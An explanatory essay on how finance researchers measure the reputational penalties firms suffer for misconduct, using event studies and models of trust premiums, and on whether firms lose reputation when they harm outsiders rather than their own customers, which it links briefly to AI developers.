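# Do companies lose reputation only when they harm their own customers? The evidence, and what it means for AI developers

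## What a reputational penalty is and how it is measured

A company that breaks the law or treats people badly can lose money through fines, damages and settlements. It can also lose money because the people it deals with become warier of it. Customers buy less or want a discount, suppliers ask for payment sooner, and lenders raise the interest rate. Finance researchers call this second loss a reputational penalty, and since the 1980s they have tried to measure it, mostly from share prices. Their best-known result is that firms pay a large reputational penalty when they cheat the people they trade with, and little or none when they harm outsiders. If that is right, markets do much to discourage fraud but very little to discourage pollution. This would matter for companies that build the most capable AI systems, because several of the gravest harms people fear from those systems would fall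 on people who never bought anything from the developer.

Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington and one of the main contributors to this research, gives the example of a plating firm whose waste poisons fishermen downstream. The fishermen buy nothing from the firm, and its customers get the same plated parts at the same price, so the customers have no self-interested reason to leave. Some might leave anyway out of disgust, but it is an open question how often disgust drives away enough business to noticeably lower a company's value.

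A counterparty is anyone who trades with the firm, whether a customer, supplier, employee, lender or investor. (Some researchers write "second party" or "related party" instead.) A third party is someone the firm harms but does not trade with, like the fishermen. Legal penalties are fines, damages and settlements, plus any clean-up or compliance costs that a court or regulator orders. The reputational penalty is the part of the firm's loss that comes from counterparties trading on terms worse for the firm after they learn of the misconduct. It excludes legal penalties and other direct costs.

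This is narrower than the everyday sense of "reputation". A company may be widely despised and still suffer no reputational penalty, as long as the people who despise it go on buying from it, lending to it and working for it on the same terms. A parts maker that the public has never heard of may incur a ruinous penalty if its two largest buyers stop trusting its safety tests. Deciding who is a counterparty and who is a third party also takes some judgement. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, a study of companies that British financial regulators had penalised, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) counted late announcements to the stock market as harm to the firm's own investors, and lax checks against money laundering as harm to third parties.

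### How an event study works

Nobody can directly observe all of the worse terms, because they are spread across thousands of contracts and many years. Researchers can instead look at the firm's share price, which reflects the future earnings investors expect, discounted to today's money. If news of misconduct leads investors to expect lost sales or more expensive loans, the price should drop when the news arrives, long before the losses appear in the accounts. An event study measures that drop.

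The researcher first fixes the event date, which *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines as the day the market first learns the news. This date can be hard to identify because newspapers often report rumours of an investigation months before a regulator confirms it. A researcher who picks the later date misses most of the fall in the share price and understates the effect.

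Next comes an estimate of how the share normally behaves. Armour and colleagues used a period of 260 trading days, ending two days before the announcement, and fitted a line relating each firm's daily return (the percentage change in its share price) to the return on the market as a whole. The line has an intercept, α, and a slope, β, which measures how strongly the share moves when the market moves. The abnormal return on day *t* is whatever the line fails to predict:

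$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

where $R_t$ is the firm's return and $R_{m,t}$ the market's. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and that α is zero. On the day the news breaks, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 6%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 points, which leaves an abnormal return of −4.8%. If investors had valued the company at $10 billion the evening before, the news cost its shareholders about $480 million.

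Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the event. The British study used three days: the day before the announcement, to catch leaks, the day itself, and the day after. Ekkayokkaya et al. advise keeping this window as short as possible. Each extra day lets in news unrelated to the misconduct. Even on a single day, a share can move for unrelated reasons, so event studies average over many firms, where such movements tend to cancel, and then check whether the average is large compared with the scatter of the individual results.

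The weak point is the estimate of how the share price would have moved without the news. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, argue that the standard models behind this estimate are almost certainly wrong in some respect, and that the error becomes serious over long horizons, in volatile markets, or when the timing of events depends on market conditions. One study they re-examined had found that political connections had large effects on share prices around the announcement of a new US Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, when daily returns exceeded 6% on several days. The effects disappeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu compared the connected firms with a portfolio of other shares chosen to match their earlier price path. However, they found the traditional method reliable for short windows and events with plausibly random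 timing.

This matters more when the effect is small. Suppose a researcher gets β wrong by 0.5 and the market falls 3% on the day of the news. The abnormal return is then off by 1.5 percentage points. That is minor compared with a 25% fall after an accounting scandal, but it could account for most or all of a 1% or 2% fall, unless such errors cancel out across the sample. Claims that some kind of misconduct carries no reputational penalty rest on small measured effects, so they depend much more on the quality of the method than claims of a large penalty do.

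### From a fall in the share price to a reputational penalty

Even a perfectly measured fall in the share price can include losses that have nothing to do with reputation. Suppose the plating firm is worth $200 million and a court orders it to pay the fishermen $20 million. If its shares lose a tenth of their value, the court order accounts for the whole fall. Every customer and lender may be dealing with the firm exactly as before, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that the scandal wiped out a tenth of its value.

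False accounts complicate the measurement further because they inflate the share price. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) illustrates this with a firm that has no debt and owns assets with a book value of $100. The market values the firm at 1.5 times book, or $150. When the managers falsely add $10 to the assets, the market value rises to $165, and when the truth comes out it drops back to $150. Shareholders lose the $15 of false value even though no customer, supplier or lender has changed their behaviour.

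The usual remedy is the residual method, which grew out of work by Sam Peltzman on false advertising and by Gregg Jarrell and Peltzman on product recalls. The researcher takes the total loss in market value and subtracts everything that has another explanation:

reputational penalty = total loss − legal penalties − other direct costs − reversal of inflated value

The last term applies only where the misconduct had inflated the share price. Whatever remains counts as the reputational penalty.

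Karpoff works this through for Xerox, the copier maker, whose accounts turned out to be false. Xerox had a market value of $16.864 billion before the news. He estimates that it would have been worth $15.725 billion with honest accounts, so the false accounts had added $1.139 billion. (Karpoff's text prints $1.039 billion, but his figures give the higher number.) The total loss in value was $5.0 billion, and the legal costs were $0.523 billion. Subtracting the legal costs and the inflated value leaves about $3.34 billion, or 67% of the loss. On this reckoning, Xerox's shareholders lost more than six times as much through damaged trading relationships as through the legal system.

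Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu regard the abnormal return of a single firm as a case study and prefer the average effect over many firms. The 2008 paper estimates this average for accounting fraud in the United States. Karpoff and his co-authors collected all 585 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the US markets regulator) and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002, and followed them until November 2005. They measured the abnormal return more simply than the British study did, by subtracting the market's return from the firm's without estimating α or β. On the day of the first revelation, often the company's own admission of irregularities, the shares fell by 25% on average. When a firm later announced that it was under investigation, they fell by a further 14%.

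Karpoff and colleagues divided the loss using the 384 firms for which they had both share prices and accounting data. These firms lost an average of 38% of their market value, summed over the days when news of the case came out. To estimate the inflated value, they multiplied each firm's largest yearly write-off of assets during the enforcement period by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

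| Part of the loss | Xerox | Karpoff and colleagues, 384 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Legal penalties | $0.523bn (10%) | $13.6bn (8.8%) |
| Reversal of inflated value | $1.139bn (23%) | $37.4bn (24.5%) |
| Residual | $3.34bn (67%) | $101.5bn (66.6%) |
| Total | $5.0bn | $152.5bn |

(The percentages in the last column are the published ones. The legal share calculated from the dollar amounts is 8.9%, which also makes the column add up to 100.) For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar on discovery plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 was the residual.

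These proportions are based on dollar totals, so the largest scandals dominate them. A $2.28 billion fine against WorldCom, the telecoms company, makes up nearly half of all the fines in the data, and a court later cut it to $750 million. The residual rises to 92% of the loss with medians instead of totals, because the median firm paid no fine or settlement. That figure is weaker evidence of reputational damage than it appears. When a firm pays no fine or settlement, there is no legal penalty to subtract, and any other cause of the loss that the researcher overlooked is counted as reputation.

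### What the residual can wrongly contain

A residual includes errors as well as the reputational loss it is meant to measure. Lost profits can cause such an error. If a bank profits from selling unsuitable savings products, it will lose that income when the regulator stops the practice, even if every client still trusts it. Investors will mark down the shares, and the loss will look like a reputational penalty.

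Armour and his co-authors tested for this by looking only at cases in which firms had harmed their customers or investors. They compared misconduct that plainly brought in money, such as selling unsuitable products, with misconduct that did not, such as failing to protect confidential data. If lost profits explained the residual, firms that had profited from their misconduct should have had larger residual losses. The estimated difference was close to zero. With only 26 cases, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that lost profits explain most of the residual.

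The plating firm saved money by not treating its waste, and its costs rise permanently once a regulator forces it to install filters. Those costs belong with the legal penalties, so a researcher who subtracts only the fine will leave them in the residual and overstate the reputational penalty. Correcting this mistake would make the small reputational penalties that researchers tend to find for pollution even smaller, so the mistake cannot explain why they are small.

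Expected future fines are harder to estimate, because American cases unfold slowly. In the 2008 study, enforcement lasted more than 50 months on average, and investors could only guess at the eventual penalties when the first bad news arrived. Karpoff and colleagues assume that investors guessed correctly on average, so they use the fines actually imposed as a measure of the fines expected. That seems a fair approximation across hundreds of firms, but it may be far off for a single company. The news may also have raised fears of further cases or tighter regulation that never came. Karpoff and colleagues reply that few firms in their sample offended again, so investors were unlikely to be pricing in a second prosecution for the same kind of offence.

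British enforcement practice between 2001 and 2011 let researchers avoid this guesswork. Regulators normally said nothing in public until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, and shareholder lawsuits hardly existed, so the market learned nearly everything from a single announcement. Armour and colleagues also discarded cases in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, or other company news arrived within a day of the announcement. This made the measurement much cleaner but cut the sample from 83 cases to 40.

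Estimates of legal costs can also be too low because companies seldom disclose what they pay their lawyers. Karpoff and colleagues calculated that even if defence costs had equalled all the fines and settlements combined, the residual would still have exceeded half of the total loss. They counted penalties at face value, although firms often pay them years later and can sometimes deduct them from tax. This makes the legal share look too big and the residual too small.

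The reversal of inflated value is probably the least certain number in the calculation. The method assumes that the market keeps applying the same multiple to the corrected accounts. But if investors paid a high price because they believed the firm was growing quickly, they will also lower the multiple when they discover that the growth was invented. The method would count that loss as reputational even if nobody's trust in the firm's products or contracts had changed. Karpoff and colleagues tried multiples 50% higher than the historical averages and still found a residual more than five times the legal penalties. The correction would have to be about 3.7 times their estimate to eliminate the residual. That seems unlikely for the sample as a whole, but quite possible for a particular company that had misled investors about its growth.

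Their definition of lost reputation is also wider than the one given above. It includes the time managers spend dealing with investigators and the cost of new internal controls, neither of which depends on a counterparty changing the terms of trade. The sample includes only firms that regulators caught and charged, which are presumably among the more serious offenders. Armour and colleagues note that a larger study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses, possibly because it included milder cases. The two-thirds figure therefore describes accounting fraud serious enough to attract federal enforcement and can't be assumed to apply to corporate misconduct in general.

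There is some evidence that the residual is more than error. If it reflects lost trust, it should be larger for firms that depend on trust, so Karpoff and colleagues compared firms within their sample. The residual made up a larger share of the loss at companies that spent money on research and development, and at companies with a high proportion of intangible assets, whose promises to customers and suppliers are hard to write into a contract. Neither relationship quite reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though the one for research spending did when they measured the residual in dollars. The residual was zero or negative for 78 of the 384 firms, so the method found no loss of reputation at about a fifth of the companies whose managers had falsified the books.

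## Theory: why the penalty might depend on who is harmed

Karpoff and colleagues found signs that fraud did more damage at companies that relied on promises too vague to write into a contract. Economists had already explained around 1980 why such companies have more to lose. They were asking why a seller who could get away with cheating would stay honest.

### The price of trust

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, model what a market could do alone, with no court to enforce promises. Managers care only about money, and buyers cannot judge the product before they buy it. But once a firm has sold one buyer a bad product, every buyer knows and never again trusts the firm to supply good quality. The firm also cannot start again in the same industry under another name.

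Klein and Leffler show that, under perfect competition, the threat of losing its customers isn't enough to keep a firm honest. The price only just covers the cost of making the good product, so an honest firm earns nothing extra and loses nothing when its customers leave. Selling one bad batch at the good product's price would earn it a profit once, so every firm would cheat. Buyers can work this out too, so they refuse to pay for anything above the lowest quality, and the better product disappears from the market although people would have paid for it.

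A higher price solves the problem by giving the firm a margin on every honest sale. The firm will stay honest as long as its future margins, discounted to today's money, are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. A higher price also increases that gain, but the firm collects it only once. Klein and Leffler calculate that at a real interest rate of 5%, some price will be high enough unless cheating would let the firm expand its output by more than 20 times what it would sell honestly.

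Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the margin has to be. In his simplest case the price of a product of quality *q* is

$$p(q) = c(q) + r\,[c(q) - c(q_0)]$$

where *c* is the cost of making it, *q*₀ is the lowest quality anyone may legally sell, and *r* is the interest rate over one period. Suppose the good version costs $80 to make, the worst legal version costs $50, and the interest rate is 10%. The price must then be $83. An honest firm earns $3 in every period, starting now, which is worth $33 today. A firm that cheats sells a $50 product for $83, makes $33 once and leaves the market. At any price below $83, cheating pays better.

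New firms do not compete the $3 away, because nobody trusts them yet. A newcomer has to sell a product that costs $80 to make for $50 until buyers learn that it is good. It loses $30 on the first sale, and the $3 it earns in each later period is a 10% return on that loss. So in the published version of the paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), the premium both deters cheating and repays the firm for building its reputation.

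A reputation in this sense is an asset, worth $33 in the example. The residual in an event study is supposed to measure the loss of this asset, since investors who learn that a firm has cheated should write off the margins it will no longer earn. A firm that never earned a premium for trust has no reputation of this kind to lose.

The mechanism works less well when buyers are slow to discover bad quality. If they discover it after three periods instead of one, the premium has to rise from $3 to nearly $10. If they have a one-in-four chance of noticing it in any period, the premium has to be $12. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of something buyers can miss even after the purchase. Klein and Leffler add that the premium must be higher when new buyers who have not heard about the bad quality keep arriving, or when old buyers forget about it.

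In both models the premium is high enough that no firm cheats. Event studies can only examine firms that did. Their managers misjudged the odds, expected nobody to notice, or had too little premium at stake. If the last reason is common, the average penalty among caught firms understates what a typical firm would lose.

*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) applied the idea to corporate crime. According to a University of Washington summary, news of fraud cost the companies in the study an average of $60.8 million each, and fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of that. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales or higher costs, but they calculated it by subtraction, so it can include errors in the estimates of the total loss and the legal costs.

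The theory does not require anyone to want to punish the firm. A shopper may drop a dishonest seller without any anger, just to avoid being cheated next. This is a large part of the theory's appeal, because punishing a company is a burden on the person who does it. In a market with thousands of buyers, each can leave the punishing to others but still has to protect herself.

### What a buyer escapes by leaving

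Neither model includes third parties. Buyers care about the price and quality of what they receive, so the plating firm's fishermen, who receive nothing, don't affect the result. The models predict no reputational penalty for pollution because they leave the fishermen out. Adding them back shows how much the prediction depends on that omission.

The following model is only an illustration and comes from none of these papers. News of misconduct raises a buyer's estimate of the chance of harm by *d*. The most she is willing to pay then falls by

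$$d\,(h + a\,x)$$

Here *h* is her avoidable exposure, the harm she would escape by no longer buying from the firm. The harm to other people is *x*, and *a* is the weight she gives to a dollar of that harm compared with a dollar of harm to herself. Suppose *d* is 4%, *h* is $100, *x* is $10,000 and *a* is 0.001. Her own exposure lowers what she will pay by $4, and her concern for others lowers it by another $0.40. The harm to others has a tenth of the effect of the harm to her, even though it is a hundred times larger.

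Suppose Shapiro's seller has to cut its price by the same amount to keep her. A $4 cut would exceed its $3 premium, so it would be selling below cost. A $0.40 cut would leave a premium of $2.60. Investors would mark the firm down in both cases, but in the second its reputation would lose only about an eighth of its value.

A customer with a weight *a* of 0.001 may value strangers exactly as much as herself. Suppose the firm has a thousand customers who buy equal amounts, and does harm in proportion to its sales. A customer who leaves prevents a thousandth of the harm. If she values strangers as much as herself but cares only about what her leaving would change, her *a* is 0.001. With a million customers, it would be 0.000001. People who refuse to take part in something wrong, whether or not their refusal achieves anything, have a larger weight.

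Whether the victims are customers is only a rough guide to *h*. A cement works in a small town might sell to local builders and cover everyone in dust, making the builders both customers and victims. But a builder who switches to imported cement still breathes the same dust, so his avoidable exposure is zero and the dust gives him no private reason to switch. For this purpose, pollution that harms buyers and non-buyers alike is the same as pollution that harms only strangers.

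The opposite can happen too. If a car's brakes fail and it hits pedestrians, everyone who drives that model learns something about their own safety. Drivers have a large *h* even if none of them has been hurt yet.

Avoidable exposure also counts only future harm. A patient whose medical records have leaked can't undo the leak by changing hospitals, although she can keep her future records somewhere safer. An insurer that overcharges people on ten-year contracts has harmed its own customers, but most of them can't leave, so the loss of business will come mainly from new buyers. If every rival has the same fault, *h* is close to zero however bad the fault is, because the buyer gains nothing by switching.

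This makes the theory harder to test. The theory is about who could escape the harm, but researchers sort cases by who suffered it, since court records and press reports usually identify the victims. The two classifications probably agree in most fraud cases, but they differ when the harm spreads through air or water, when contracts lock customers in, or when a whole industry behaves the same way.

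### Buyers, staff and investors with a conscience

The *a* of 0.001 was an assumption, and someone who thinks companies lose reputation for harming strangers could dispute it. But even with this *a*, the buyer would pay $400 less for the product if the harm to others were $10 million instead of $10,000 and everything else stayed the same. If a disaster is large enough, even a tiny concern for strangers outweighs any ordinary concern about the product. This assumes that concern grows in proportion to the harm, which is doubtful, but the effect could be large even if concern grows more slowly.

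Competition also makes it easier for buyers to act on moral concerns. If a rival sells nearly the same thing for 30 cents more, a buyer who would pay 40 cents extra to avoid the guilty firm will switch. Weak moral preferences can therefore shift a lot of sales where products are alike and switching is easy, but they would do little to a company whose product has no close substitute.

Employees may matter more than customers as counterparties. An employee takes part in what the company does and has to explain it to friends and family, so she probably gives the harm more weight than someone who buys the product once a year. A company that must pay more to recruit, or loses engineers it can't replace, bears a reputational penalty in the strict sense even if its sales don't fall. Investors who sell on principle put less pressure on the company because other investors can buy the shares. The price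 stays down only if the remaining buyers want a discount.

On this view, the loss should rise with *x* even when *h* is zero, and it should be larger for a brand that shoppers recognise than for a maker of components. No theory of self-protection predicts this. Laboratory markets can measure *a* directly, though only at small stakes.

The best test of the counterparty theory would be conduct that breaks no law and cheats no customer. *Grey areas* (Jackson, Brammer and colleagues, 2014) collects short essays from an Oxford symposium on this kind of conduct, which people are likely to judge irresponsible and which often leads to scandal. Karpoff contributed, as did several scholars of organisations. If the conduct is legal, there is no fine to subtract from the company's loss, and if no customer was cheated, the theory, taken strictly, predicts no share-price reaction. A lasting loss of business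 after such a scandal would be hard to explain without moral preferences or one of the mechanisms below.

### Harm to outsiders as evidence

Even a purely selfish customer may have reason to care about the harm to the fishermen. The plating firm promised a regulator that it would treat its waste, and it lied. It has also promised its customers a certain plating thickness, which most of them never measure. A customer who learns that the managers falsify records might reasonably wonder whether the plating is as thick as promised. If the news raises her estimate of the chance of defective parts by one percentage point, and such parts would cost her $100, she will pay $1 less, which is two and a half times what she gave up out of concern for others in the earlier example.

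Klein and Leffler exclude this possibility by assumption. All their firms have the same technology, and all their managers are equally indifferent to honesty. Buyers already know that any manager would cheat if it were profitable, so they learn nothing about anyone's character from an incident. If managers differ in their scruples, or firms differ in how well they control their staff, buyers can learn something about a firm from the harm it does to outsiders, and the distinction between counterparties and third parties becomes less clear. The two accounts seem to differ mainly on whether such differences exist, and realistically, managers surely do differ.

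How much customers should infer from harm to others depends on the kind of misconduct. A company that dumps waste to keep its prices low harms strangers in a way that benefits its customers. Some clients may like a bank that doesn't ask where money came from, because it seems discreet. In such cases the signal to customers could be neutral or even favourable. The signal is worst for the company when the misconduct involved deceit or the failure of a system that also protects customers.

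So the size of the loss should depend much more on what the episode reveals than on how many people it hurt. A company should lose few customers over a spill caused by a freak storm, and more over a smaller spill that its managers hid. The loss should also be smaller when customers can inspect the product themselves and when the company replaces the people responsible, though new management might equally calm buyers who objected on moral grounds.

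### Outrage and the regulator

Public anger can affect a company even if its customers don't react. Voters complain, legislators hold hearings, and the agency that licenses the firm becomes harder to deal with. *Marshalling Reputation to Minimize Problematic Business Conduct* treats companies as repeat players that rely on the continued goodwill of both customers and regulators. A regulator's goodwill may be worth more to a bank, a drug maker or an oil company than that of any single customer.

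The expected cost of new rules is a legal penalty, but it easily ends up in the residual, where it looks like a reaction from customers. A large fall in share price after an oil spill or an explosion therefore may not prove that the public punishes companies.

If investors fear new rules, shares in competitors that had no part in the harm should fall too, while the guilty firm's sales hold steady, but if customers are leaving one company in disgust, its competitors should gain. Klein and Leffler mention another possible cause of a fall across the industry. When buyers can't tell which firm made a product, one firm's bad quality reduces sales across the industry. Industry sales figures would distinguish this explanation from fear of new rules.

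### Noticing, and finding out

The accounts so far assume that people know what the company did. Michael Barnett, a management scholar, doubts that they usually do. In *Why stakeholders ignore firm misconduct* (2014), he breaks the reaction into three steps. A stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in the firm, has to notice the misconduct, judge that it was misconduct, and then decide to punish it. Attention is limited at every step, so much misconduct goes unpunished even by people who would disapprove of it. As an invented example, if 40% of customers hear the news, half of those think the company did wrong, and a quarter of those act, only 5% of all customers do anything.

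*The Rise and Stall of Stakeholder Influence* argues that although social media lets even people with no direct dealings with a firm reach a mass audience, the flood of information has limited their influence overall. More people can make demands, so each demand gets less attention. Barnett (2016), in *Mind: the gap*, concludes that formal regulation may prove necessary under many conditions.

Limited attention could produce the same pattern as the counterparty theory, because people tend to notice when a company cheats them but may never hear about the fishermen. If everyone were fully informed, Barnett's account implies that many more customers might act, while the counterparty theory implies that they would keep buying as before. Better disclosure would therefore help only if limited attention is the cause.

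The legal scholar Roy Shapira argues in *Law and Reputation* that stakeholders overreact to some corporate conduct and underreact to other conduct, and that lawsuits and investigations change how they react. While deciding whether to impose a penalty, the legal system also produces information about what top managers knew, when they knew it and whether they could have stopped the harm. Outsiders can use that information even if the fine is trivial.

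The signal theory needs the kind of evidence Shapira describes. A press report can establish that a river is poisoned, but a selfish customer would want to know whether the managers knew, and an internal memo that comes out at trial may establish that they did. Writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), Shapira therefore criticises settlements in which a company neither admits nor denies the charges. He says they may suit the parties but are bad for the public, because they produce too little relevant information. US District Judge Jed Rakoff drew attention to the Securities and Exchange Commission's use of such settlements in three cases.

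The same post faults both sides in the debate over regulation. It argues that people who want to leave discipline to the market underestimate how much the law helps the market discipline itself. Shapiro's formula gives a separate reason to think so. If the government raised the legal minimum quality so that the worst legal product cost $65 to make, the premium needed to keep the maker of an $80 product honest would fall from $3 to $1.50, because cheating would save less.

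A court case will not always have this effect. Beddeleem's chapter, also called *Law and Reputation*, builds on Shapira's work and sets out three conditions for proceedings to affect a reputation. The information has to spread, the judicial process has to certify that it is reliable, and people have to attribute the conduct to the right party. The last condition may often fail when a subsidiary or contractor did the damage and the public knows only the parent company's name, or only the contractor's.

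Shapira's argument also implies that event studies can understate the penalty, because they usually cover only a few days around the first news. If the damaging facts come out at trial, part of the reputational loss will come years after the accident. An event study would miss that part unless investors foresaw what the trial would reveal.

### What would tell the theories apart

Each account implies at least one observation that the others would struggle to explain.

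| Account | What the loss mainly depends on | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty theory | Harm the buyer escapes by leaving | Fully informed buyers stay with a firm that gravely harmed outsiders and leave one that slightly harmed them |
| Moral preferences | Harm to others, and concern for them | Buyers or staff leave although they can verify that they are safe themselves |
| Harm as evidence | What the episode reveals about managers and controls | Of two equal spills, only the one managers hid costs the firm customers, and mostly those who can't check the product |
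| Outrage and regulation | The expected political response | Innocent rivals lose value while the guilty firm's sales hold steady |
| Limited attention | Whether people notice, judge and act | The same offence costs more in a quiet news week |
| Courts as informants | Facts that proceedings bring out | Customers leave when trial documents appear, and stay after a settlement without admission |

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one case, and some push in opposite directions. After a chemical leak, a few customers may leave in disgust while others decide that the firm's low prices are worth keeping. The counterparty theory predicts an average loss near zero, but the same result could occur because customers never heard of the leak or because the product has no substitute. A loss near zero would be much stronger evidence for the theory in a case that everyone knew about, where buyers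 had an equally good alternative at the same price.

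## Event studies of fraud and regulatory offences, sorted by victim

The main evidence for the counterparty theory comes from event studies that sort offences by victim and compare how far share prices fell. The theory predicts that a firm will lose much more than its legal penalties if it cheated its customers, but roughly the penalties alone if it cheated strangers.

### The American comparisons

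Karpoff and Lott's 1993 study of corporate fraud and a 2009 study by Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs compared reputational losses by type of victim. According to Armour and colleagues' summary, both found large, statistically significant losses when the misconduct hurt customers, suppliers or investors. When it hurt outsiders, the losses were small, and chance alone could explain them.

Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs also examined the companies' earnings, which gives a check that does not rely on subtraction. After the allegations, earnings fell and the companies became riskier, and both changes were consistently greater when the victim was a related party. Losing customers would lower earnings, but so would ending a profitable fraud, so the earnings figures support the theory without proving it.

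Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, looked for direct signs that customers had left public corporations accused of federal crimes. She found that reports of ended or suspended customer relationships often accompanied the allegations. These reports are evidence that customers changed their behaviour, which share prices can only suggest. They do not show how much business the firms lost, or how many firms would have lost a contract anyway. When the customer is a government agency, a suspension may also be closer to a legal penalty than to a loss of trust.

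Alexander also found that offences harming only private parties tended to lead to civil or market sanctions and seldom to criminal ones. The customer frauds that reach a criminal court are therefore probably worse than average, so a study that compares them with crimes against outsiders may partly be comparing serious offences with milder ones.

The American studies also share a timing problem. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) traces 1,099 cases that the SEC brought for false financial statements between 1978 and 2011, and counts 10,415 separate pieces of news, about 9.5 per case. A researcher who measures the share price reaction only at the first announcement misses whatever investors learned later. Adding up the reactions to every announcement brings in more unrelated news with each one.

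### British fines, announced once

Britain offered an unusual way around this problem. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks, insurers and markets until 2013, investigated firms in private. If it concluded that a firm had broken the rules, it sent a warning notice of the action it proposed, and the firm could reply. If the reply did not change its mind, the FSA issued a final notice with a summary of the facts and the exact fine and compensation. Firms usually settled in the hope of a smaller penalty, but the FSA still issued a final notice, so settling did not keep a case out of the data. The London Stock Exchange handled companies on its junior market similarly.

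Armour and colleagues started with all 341 press statements about enforcement between 2001 and January 2011. They dropped those about individuals or unlisted companies, which left 83. They then excluded 28 because of early leaks, 7 because the compensation was unclear, 5 because of other company news and 3 because the company changed owner during the investigation, leaving 40 cases.

In 26 of these cases, the firm had wronged its own customers or investors. Ten firms had sold unsuitable products, often savings policies meant to pay off a mortgage. Six had been late to tell the stock market something shareholders needed to know. Others had published misleading advertisements or failed to keep clients' money separate from their own.

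In the other 14 cases, the people harmed did not trade with the firm. Four banks had lax checks against money laundering, and seven firms had failed to report their trades properly to the regulator. The remaining three included Deutsche Bank, which had traded shares in the lorry maker Scania while collecting investors' orders for them.

These are the average results for the three-day window, as percentages of each firm's market value:

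| Who was harmed | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Return after subtracting payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Outsiders (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | +0.43% |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |

The firms that harmed customers or investors did not recover over the following ten days, so the fall was probably not a brief overreaction. The small rise after offences against outsiders was not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator did not find something worse, such as an offence against customers.

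### What "nine times" refers to

People often cite this study for the claim that reputational losses are nine times the fine, but the wording of the claim varies within the paper. The abstract compares the reputational loss with fines, the introduction compares the whole share-price reaction with the penalties, and the conclusion compares the whole fall in share price with fines and compensation together. These comparisons give quite different ratios when applied to the published averages.

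| Ratio | All 40 cases | Customers or investors harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss beyond payments ÷ fine | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| Loss beyond payments ÷ fine and compensation | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Whole fall ÷ fine | 11.2 | 20.2 |
| Whole fall ÷ fine and compensation | 6.2 | 8.5 |

Only the abstract's wording is accurate. The "nine times" figure is the part of the loss beyond all payments, divided by the fine alone. It averages two groups with very different losses, so it describes neither. Beyond what they paid, firms that harmed customers or investors lost about 18 times their fines, while firms that harmed outsiders had no measurable loss.

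Even the ratio of 9.4 for all 40 cases is uncertain, because the average fine of 0.19% for offences against outsiders is hard to reconcile with the paper's own list of cases. The 14 fines on that list average about £1.6 million, which is 0.19% of a company worth about £830 million. But the firms that paid included HSBC, UBS and Deutsche Bank, and the median company in the whole sample was worth £19 billion. If the true percentage is much lower, the ratio would be well above nine. The finding about outsiders would barely change, since the average return would be +0.24% even with no fine to subtract.

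Ratios like this also hide how small the losses were, because a large multiple of a tiny fine can still be a small loss. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that false accounts cost American firms over 7.5 times as much in reputation as in legal penalties. The closest British equivalent, which divides the loss beyond fines and compensation by the fines and compensation themselves, is also about 7.5 for firms that harmed customers or investors. But the American firms lost 38% of their market value in total, and the British firms lost 2.6%.

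### Cheated customers and false accounts

British companies' losses after they cheated customers were far too small to destroy them. The 25% average first-day fall after accounting fraud is not comparable, because investors were the victims and part of their loss was the reversal of an inflated price. A bank that sells unsuitable pensions should expect a much smaller fall, even though customers and investors are both counterparties.

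Published averages are probably also too large. De Batz and Kočenda (2023), in *Financial Crime and Punishment*, collected 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crime, covering about 32,500 offences in 17 countries. The average published fall was 4.8% over the event window, or 1.8% per day. They tested for publication bias, the preference of researchers and journals for large, significant results. If small studies are published only when chance exaggerates the fall enough to make it significant, they will report larger falls than more precise studies. After correcting for this bias, they estimate an average fall of 2.1%, or 0.5% per day. Their claim that the literature exaggerates the fall more than threefold refers to the daily figures.

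They also found larger falls for accounting fraud, for allegations, and for countries with common-law systems such as the United States. The 111 studies cover insider dealing and price manipulation, which mostly hurt other traders, as well as fraud on the firm's own shareholders, so these results do not settle who has to be harmed for a firm's reputation to suffer. But they are a reason to expect the true gap between the two kinds of victim to be smaller than the published one, because a study that finds a large loss for customer fraud and none for other offences is much easier to publish than one that finds losses of 1% and 0.5%.

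The smaller losses that Haslem, Hutton and Smith found in corporate lawsuits fit this pattern. Their sample included suits that involved neither a regulator nor a class action. If ordinary disputes with trading partners cost a firm little, the victim's identity only partly explains a large loss. The offence must also be serious or certain enough to change other customers' minds about the firm.

### How much fourteen cases can show

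The British study gives much stronger evidence that firms lose reputation when they wrong customers or investors than that they lose none when they wrong outsiders. The second claim is weaker because a loss that researchers cannot detect may still exist.

For the 14 cases with outside victims, the published figures imply a standard error (how much the average would vary by chance from one sample to another) of about 1.05 percentage points. The estimate after subtracting payments is +0.43%, so the conventional 95% range runs from a loss of about 1.8% to a gain of about 2.7%. That range includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 1.7%, which is nine times the fine that the paper reports for this group.

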